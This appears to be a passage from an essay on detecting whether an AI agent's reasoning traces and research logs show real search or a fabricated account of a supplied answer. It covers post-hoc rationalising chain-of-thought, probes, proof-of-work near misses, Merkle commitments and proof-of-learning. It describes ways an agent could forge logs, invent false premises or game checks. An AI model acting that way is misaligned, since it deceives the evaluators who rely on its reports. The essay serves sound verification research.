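Researchers who build a detector need traces whose origin they know. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) made some by training a model to write answer-first traces. They gave it 5,000 examples for each of three kinds of puzzle, such as counting working days between dates. Each prompt included the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning that led to it.

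Their main test for such traces, called *Necessity*, compares the probability of the model's answer with the trace, *p*, and without it, *q*:

Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If the trace raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 0.91. If the probability is 0.9 with or without the trace, the score is 0, because the trace didn't help. The puzzles suited this test because another small model solved at most 18% of them without written reasoning and at least 92% with it.

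As training went on, the answer-first model scored further and further below a model trained on the same traces without the answer in the prompt. The test had an unrealistic advantage, which makes this result less encouraging than it looks. When Liu and colleagues removed the trace to measure *q*, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could copy it without reasoning.

An examiner who suspects secret help wouldn't have that prompt. If she gave the same model the puzzle without the answer, the model would presumably need its reasoning again and get a healthy score. Liu and colleagues also report differences between groups of traces, not how often the test would misjudge a single trace.

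Testing whether an agent needed its trace to reach the answer can also wrongly flag a genuine trace as invented. An originator that can solve an easy problem without writing out the steps doesn't need a trace. Even on harder problems, much of a genuine trace may be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine describes research on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

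### Early guesses and false alarms

An agent can produce an answer-first trace without any outside help by guessing the answer and then writing an argument for it. Medawar thought scientists normally begin with a guess, and language models often seem to do so too.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, meaning another program they can use. In some cases, a probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the model's activations to push it towards the other decision, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

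*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for final answers. When models were pushed towards a wrong answer, their reasoning sometimes included invented false premises to support it, and sometimes included true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

A model's confidence also affects its reasoning trace. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly small models favoured an answer before reasoning. On common-sense questions, the more confident a model was, the shorter its reasoning and the fewer objections it raised to the other options. An examiner might therefore mistake a confident model's short, one-sided trace for a sign that the answer was supplied.

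How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from unfinished traces. They tried three methods, which were using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and having another model read the text so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text couldn't yet predict the answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy.

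On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, there was still a noticeable gap between the probe and the reader. False alarms from early guesses should therefore be rarer on hard problems, but they will still occur.

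Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so a change of direction in a trace is some evidence that the model really was uncertain. But their results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same step as the backtracking, so an examiner couldn't use a probe to verify a particular reversal.

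A probe that seems to detect a model's settled answer may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model about to write the name of an option must already represent that name in its activations. They tested this on logic puzzles, just before the model first mentioned a wrong option. One probe identified the option about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%.

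When Han and colleagues used a different model, exam questions and another kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. They changed all three at once, so they can't say which change mattered. An examiner would have to run the same comparison on her own model and problem before trusting a probe that appears to detect an early answer.

Suppose that a detector flags 90% of recipients, and that it also flags the 40% of originators who guess the answer early and then justify it. If the two groups are equally common, a flagged agent has a 69% chance of being a recipient. If only 5% of originators guess correctly at the start, that chance rises to 95%. The examiner therefore needs to know how often an honest agent would guess the answer.

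To check whether an early answer in a trace is suspicious, an evaluator can give the problem to fresh copies of the model and ask each for an immediate answer. If most of them give the same answer as the trace, its early appearance is no reason for suspicion. The copies could still all be recalling the answer, since they have the same training.

The number of possible answers matters as well. Nearly all the probe experiments used questions with a few fixed options, where a blind guess is right a fifth or a quarter of the time. The unit distance conjecture is either true or false, so an originator could easily guess in the first minute that it is false. Nobody would guess all three coordinates of Alpöge's map. If a model's activations contained the complete map before the model had written any reasoning, the examiner could practically rule out a lucky guess, but she would still have to consider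 whether the model had worked it out internally or in an earlier session.

An originator that writes its account after solving the problem also has the answer when it writes. The account is then answer-first by definition, however long the search took, and its trajectory anchoring could be as high as in a search history invented by a recipient. These methods can count against an agent only if the examiner knows that the agent wrote the trace during the search.

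## Setting up a search so that it leaves evidence that is costly to forge

An examiner who sets the rules before a search starts can know when the agent wrote its account and decide what it must record. She can choose details that would take an agent that was given the solution about as much work to invent as to find by searching.

Dead ends are strong evidence of a search when each one is hard to find, easy to check and tied to the agent that found it. Ordinary dead ends rarely meet all three conditions. A student's failed measure of consistency takes a minute to check, but inventing one takes little longer. A failed training run takes hours of chip time to produce and usually as many to check. Either could have come from someone else's notes. Cryptographers have designed searches whose dead ends meet these conditions better.

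### Near misses in a hash search

A *hash function* turns any text into a fixed number of bits that look random. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash unpredictably, so the fastest known way to find a text whose hash begins with many zeros is to try one text after another. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes using this search as a kind of postage for email. The sender's computer finds a suitable text and attaches it to the message, and the receiving server checks it by computing a single hash. The delay hardly matters for one email but adds up over a million.

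Suppose an agent has to find a text whose hash begins with 20 zero bits. Each bit is 0 half the time, so one text in 2²⁰ qualifies and the search takes 1,048,576 tries on average. One text in 4,096 has a hash that begins with at least 12 zeros, so an average search also turns up about 256 of these near misses. A count of 256 typically varies by √256 = 16 through chance, so it gives the number of tries to within about 6%.

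A recipient who has only the winning text can't use it to find the near misses, because the hash of one text gives no information about the hash of another. To supply 256 near misses, he has to try about a million texts, which means repeating the whole search. By then he has a 63% chance of having found a winning text of his own.

The examiner can also check every near miss, since that takes her only 256 hashes. A recipient therefore can't save work by preparing only the attempts she will ask about.

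She shouldn't insist on 256, though. A few very long searches raise the average, so about 63% of honest searchers would finish with fewer near misses. About one in ten would find the winning text within the first 100,000 tries or so and have only about 25 near misses. The count estimates how much an agent searched, so it will be low for an originator who found the text early by luck.

The count also measures computation rather than time. A recipient with a thousand computers could do the million tries in a thousandth of the time, so a deadline may not stop him. Back describes another puzzle that can only be solved one step at a time, so extra machines don't help, but its solutions take much longer to check.

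So far, nothing stops an originator from handing over her near misses along with the winning text. Hashcash prevents a similar kind of reuse by requiring each text to include the name of the service it is for. An examiner could require the agent's own name instead. If a recipient then replaces the originator's name with his own, all the hashes change, so the near misses become worthless. He could still pay somebody to run a search with his name in the texts.

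Back also worried that an attacker could spend a year preparing texts that are all valid on the same day. To limit this, Back suggested including a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, because a text that contains them can't be older than the draw.

### How mining pools pay for failure

Bitcoin miners do this kind of search for money. They hash variants of a block of data until one hash is low enough to earn a reward, which was 50 bitcoins in 2011. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) gives the example of a miner called Bob, whose computer tries a billion hashes a second. Bob has a 1.18% chance of earning a reward in a day and will wait about three months on average for his first one.

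Most miners therefore join a pool and share the rewards, and the pool has to measure how much work each member did even though almost none of them find a winning block. Members prove their work by submitting near misses, called *shares*, which each take about 4.3 billion tries to find. Bob would find about 20,000 a day, enough to measure his work to within 0.7%. Rosenfeld explains that looking for shares and looking for a winning block are the same work, so a member can't do one without the other.

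The data that miners hash also determines who gets the reward. According to *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014), pool members mine with the pool manager's public key, so a winning block pays the pool. If a member replaced that key with his own, the hash would change and the block would almost certainly no longer win. To keep members' work separate, the pool gives each connection a unique string to include in the data it hashes, as Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* specifies.

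Shares prove that a member worked, but not that he handed over what he found. Rosenfeld describes a saboteur who submits ordinary shares, collects his pay and throws away any winning block. One defence is a "pop quiz", in which the pool occasionally assigns work with a known solution and flags members who don't report it. Rosenfeld thinks this catches too few saboteurs and flags too many honest members. He prefers to change Bitcoin so that miners can't tell which of their shares are winning blocks.

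### Checking that an agent searched everywhere

Near misses show roughly how much an agent searched, but not where. This matters when someone splits a search among many strangers' computers. If only one of a thousand computers has the answer in its part of the range, each of the others can correctly report "nothing found" without searching.

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) deals with this by planting values that the searcher must report. Suppose the task is to find which input to a function produces a certain output, and the function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The supervisor secretly picks some inputs from each participant's range, computes their outputs and mixes these with the real target. Each participant must report every input that produces any output on the list, and the only way to find those inputs is to try the inputs in the range.

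A participant who skips a tenth of the range still has a 59% chance of finding all five planted values, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With 50 planted values, that chance falls to 0.5%. A participant who knows there are only five can stop after finding the fifth, which on average saves a sixth of the work, so the supervisor should keep the number of planted values secret or add some targets that no input produces.

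Participants may also compare lists to find the real target, since it is the only one that appears on all of them. Du and Goodrich (2005), in *Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing*, consider groups of participants who skip work or keep valuable finds for themselves. Their schemes inject decoys, which they call chaff.

An examiner can do without planted values if the searcher commits to every result before learning which ones the examiner will check. The usual method is a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of all the results into one. For the first four values of *n*² + *n* + 41, it works like this:

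1. The searcher hashes 41 and 43 together to get *A*, and 47 and 53 together to get *B*.
2. She hashes *A* and *B* together to get a single hash, called the root, and sends it to the examiner.
3. The examiner picks a value at random, say the one for *n* = 2.
4. The searcher sends 47, 53 and *A*.
5. The examiner calculates that 47 is correct, then recomputes *B* and the root to check that 47 was in the original list.

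The searcher can't correct a false value after step 3, because changing it would change the root. Even for a list of 1,048,576 results, each check needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 256 bits.

If the searcher skipped a fraction *f* of the results and the examiner checks *m* at random, then

probability that the gap goes unnoticed = (1 − *f*)^*m*

Someone who skipped a fraction *f* = 0.1 of the results would pass *m* = 50 checks about 0.5% of the time, but someone who skipped only 1% would pass 61% of the time. TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a working system that penalises people who pad their real solutions with fake ones. If half of someone's solutions are fake, three checks catch the fraud 87.5% of the time.

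The formula assumes that the searcher has no control over which results the examiner checks. If a fixed rule used the root to choose them, someone who had skipped a tenth of the work could keep making trivial changes to his list until the rule selected nothing from the part he skipped. That would take about 200 attempts on average, which a computer could make quickly.

It also assumes that nobody can guess a result without doing the work. In the AI project on the Riemann hypothesis, a recipient could have committed to "failed" for all 650 first-round conjectures and passed every check. If a recipient can guess a skipped result with probability *g*, the gap goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *f*(1 − *g*))^*m*. Someone who did none of the work but guesses correctly 95% of the time would pass 50 checks nearly 8% of the time. The searcher should therefore commit to something more specific,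 such as where each conjecture first failed.

Checking can also be expensive. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues note in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008) that verifying the output of many tasks takes as much work as producing it. For the 480 training experiments that averaged about $45 each, 50 checks would cost about $2,250, or roughly a tenth of the cost of the whole search.

### Logging how a model learned

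Training a machine-learning model resembles research more than guessing hashes does. The model's weights start random, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's error on a small batch of data. After thousands of these steps, the model is finished, and anyone who steals a copy can claim to have trained it.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, propose that developers prove they did the work of training a model by keeping a log of its weights at regular intervals, the data used at each step and the training settings. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp so that a thief can't claim to have published it first. Developers who want to keep the data private must publish hashes of it, so that they can't later invent data to fit the log.

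The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the logged steps and checks that the result is close to the next saved set. She has to accept small differences because the same training steps give slightly different results on different hardware. To save work, she repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, since a forger's errors should be easiest to see there. For example, suppose each pass through the data takes 1,000 steps and the developer saves the weights every 100 steps. If she checks the two largest changes in each pass, she repeats a fifth of the training.

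Jia and colleagues noted that a thief could defeat these checks by training a stolen model for a few more steps, logging them honestly, and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The verifier therefore also runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, as many do, they must also supply a log for that model and for any model it was based on.

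*Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021) concluded that constructing a training log backwards from a model's finished weights would take at least as much work as training the model. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to forge logs with less work than training takes.

Even a log that passes every check is limited evidence of what happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that reproducing a logged computation shows only that it is plausible. It adds that several different sets of weights may fall within the verifier's tolerance, so a successful check doesn't single out one history.

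### When nobody can list the attempts in advance

Proofs, designs and most research differ from a hash search in ways that favour the recipient.

| | Hash search | Machine-learning experiments | Attempts at a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Known and constant | Measurable in chip hours | Varies and is hard to measure |
| Cost of checking it | One hash | Usually a full rerun | Minutes to days of expert time |
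| Can a recipient guess the result? | No | Often the direction, less often the size | Usually, since most attempts fail |
| Does the solution help him find near misses? | No | Somewhat | A lot |

The most important difference between a hash search and a mathematical one may be how much the solution helps a recipient produce near misses. In a hash search, near misses are the best evidence of work because a winning text is useless for finding them. They are some of the worst evidence in mathematics, since anyone can turn Alpöge's map into a failed one by changing a coefficient.

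A mathematician also can't list her attempts in advance, because each failure affects what she tries next. The examiner therefore has no fixed range in which to plant values and no total from which to calculate what fraction is missing. Checking 50 logged attempts may show that all 50 were real, but it won't show whether the log omits an afternoon the agent spent reading somebody else's solution.

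Some parts of a research project are still regular enough for these schemes. A program that tests every polynomial map up to a certain size works through a fixed list, so the agent can commit to the results. The agent should record the value of each determinant at a point chosen in advance, not only that the determinant wasn't constant, because a recipient could guess that much. The examiner has to use weaker methods for the rest of the project.

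### Dated logs

An agent can keep a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and send the latest hash to the examiner every hour. The hashes don't reveal the log's contents, but the examiner can use them when she later reads the log to detect whether the agent changed, removed or reordered old entries. Each hash also shows that the entries it covers existed by the time she received it. If an entry contains an unpredictable public value, such as Back's lottery numbers, the agent must have completed that entry after the value was published.

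These dates show when each entry was written, not when the agent had the idea. An agent that already has the solution can invent a search and log it hour by hour, or copy old notes into new entries. It could also keep twenty logs and show only the most convincing one, so the examiner should have it register a single log at the start.

A dated log makes some kinds of faking harder. Someone who was given the solution has to invent the failures before he knows what the examiner will ask, and he can't revise them afterwards. The log is most persuasive when it records substantial progress from before anyone else had the solution. For example, dated drafts from before the *Principia* came out would have supported Leibniz's story far better than his essay did.

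### Isolated runs

An examiner can restore a copy of an AI agent saved before it received any solution, disconnect it from the network, give it the problem and record everything that enters the run, including messages from people. Unlike a time-stamped log, this setup lets her rule out that the agent looked up the solution or got it from a person during the run.

The evaluator should run the test herself or have a neutral party run it. A developer who controls the machine could put the solution in a file, or run the agent a thousand times with different hints and publish one success. She therefore needs to know how many runs took place and what the prompts were. For example, the second copy of Fable had no counterexample in its session, but its directions came from a copy that did.

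Cutting off the network also prevents the agent from reading the literature, which an honest researcher would do. The examiner can supply a fixed collection of papers, but then she has to be confident that the solution isn't among them. If she searches them hurriedly, she could easily miss a solution as well hidden as the one to Erdős problem #1043.

Isolation can't remove what the model learned in training, so it works best on problems that were open when training ended, like the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, or on problems that the examiner made up and never published. The developer can publish a hash of the model's weights before the solution becomes public to show that nobody trained the model further afterwards.

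### Planted false leads

In research, a looser counterpart to planted values is a false lead, such as a lemma with a subtle error, that the examiner puts among the papers an agent may read. An agent that works through the papers might try the lemma, find the error and record it, while one that already has a complete proof has no need to open the paper.

Suppose that originators record the error in a planted lemma 60% of the time and unprepared recipients 10% of the time. If an agent records the errors in three independent lemmas, the likelihood ratio favoring an originator over an unprepared recipient is 6³ = 216. But a recipient who suspects a trap can check all the lemmas without searching for the solution, and may then record more of the errors than an originator whose route needed none of the lemmas. As with the pop quiz, the examiner will probably miss some cheats and suspect some honest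 agents.

False leads can be more decisive when an agent has promised not to look anything up. The examiner can put a solution with a distinctive mistake where only an agent that broke the promise would find it. If the agent's answer contains that mistake, the agent almost certainly copied it. If it doesn't, the agent may have kept its promise, found a correct solution elsewhere, or noticed the mistake and fixed it.

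### Work that didn't produce the solution

Even perfect evidence of work doesn't prove that the solution came from that work. Suppose a student finds a proof online on Monday, spends the rest of the week trying honestly but unsuccessfully to prove the result himself, and submits the online proof on Friday. His log has the right dates and every failure in it is real, but he still received the proof rather than working it out himself.

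In the hash search, the winning text can contain the searcher's name, and nobody can replace that name without repeating the search. A proof stays the same when someone else signs it, so the examiner has to look for a connection between the recorded work and the solution.

In proof-of-learning, the stolen weights in the lucky-start trick enter at the beginning of the log, so the examiner of a research log should find out what the agent had before its first entry. Jia and colleagues concentrate their checks on the largest changes between saved weights. The equivalent in a research log is the biggest leap from one entry to the next, such as an entry that suddenly contains the key idea after days of unrelated failures. Such a leap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying, because genuine insights can look the same.

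If the agent is software and someone saved its state just before the leap, she can test the leap directly by starting fresh copies from that state without network access. If most of them reach the key idea within the time the original took, the idea was an ordinary next step from the recorded work. If none of 20 copies do, she should ask what else reached the agent between those two entries.
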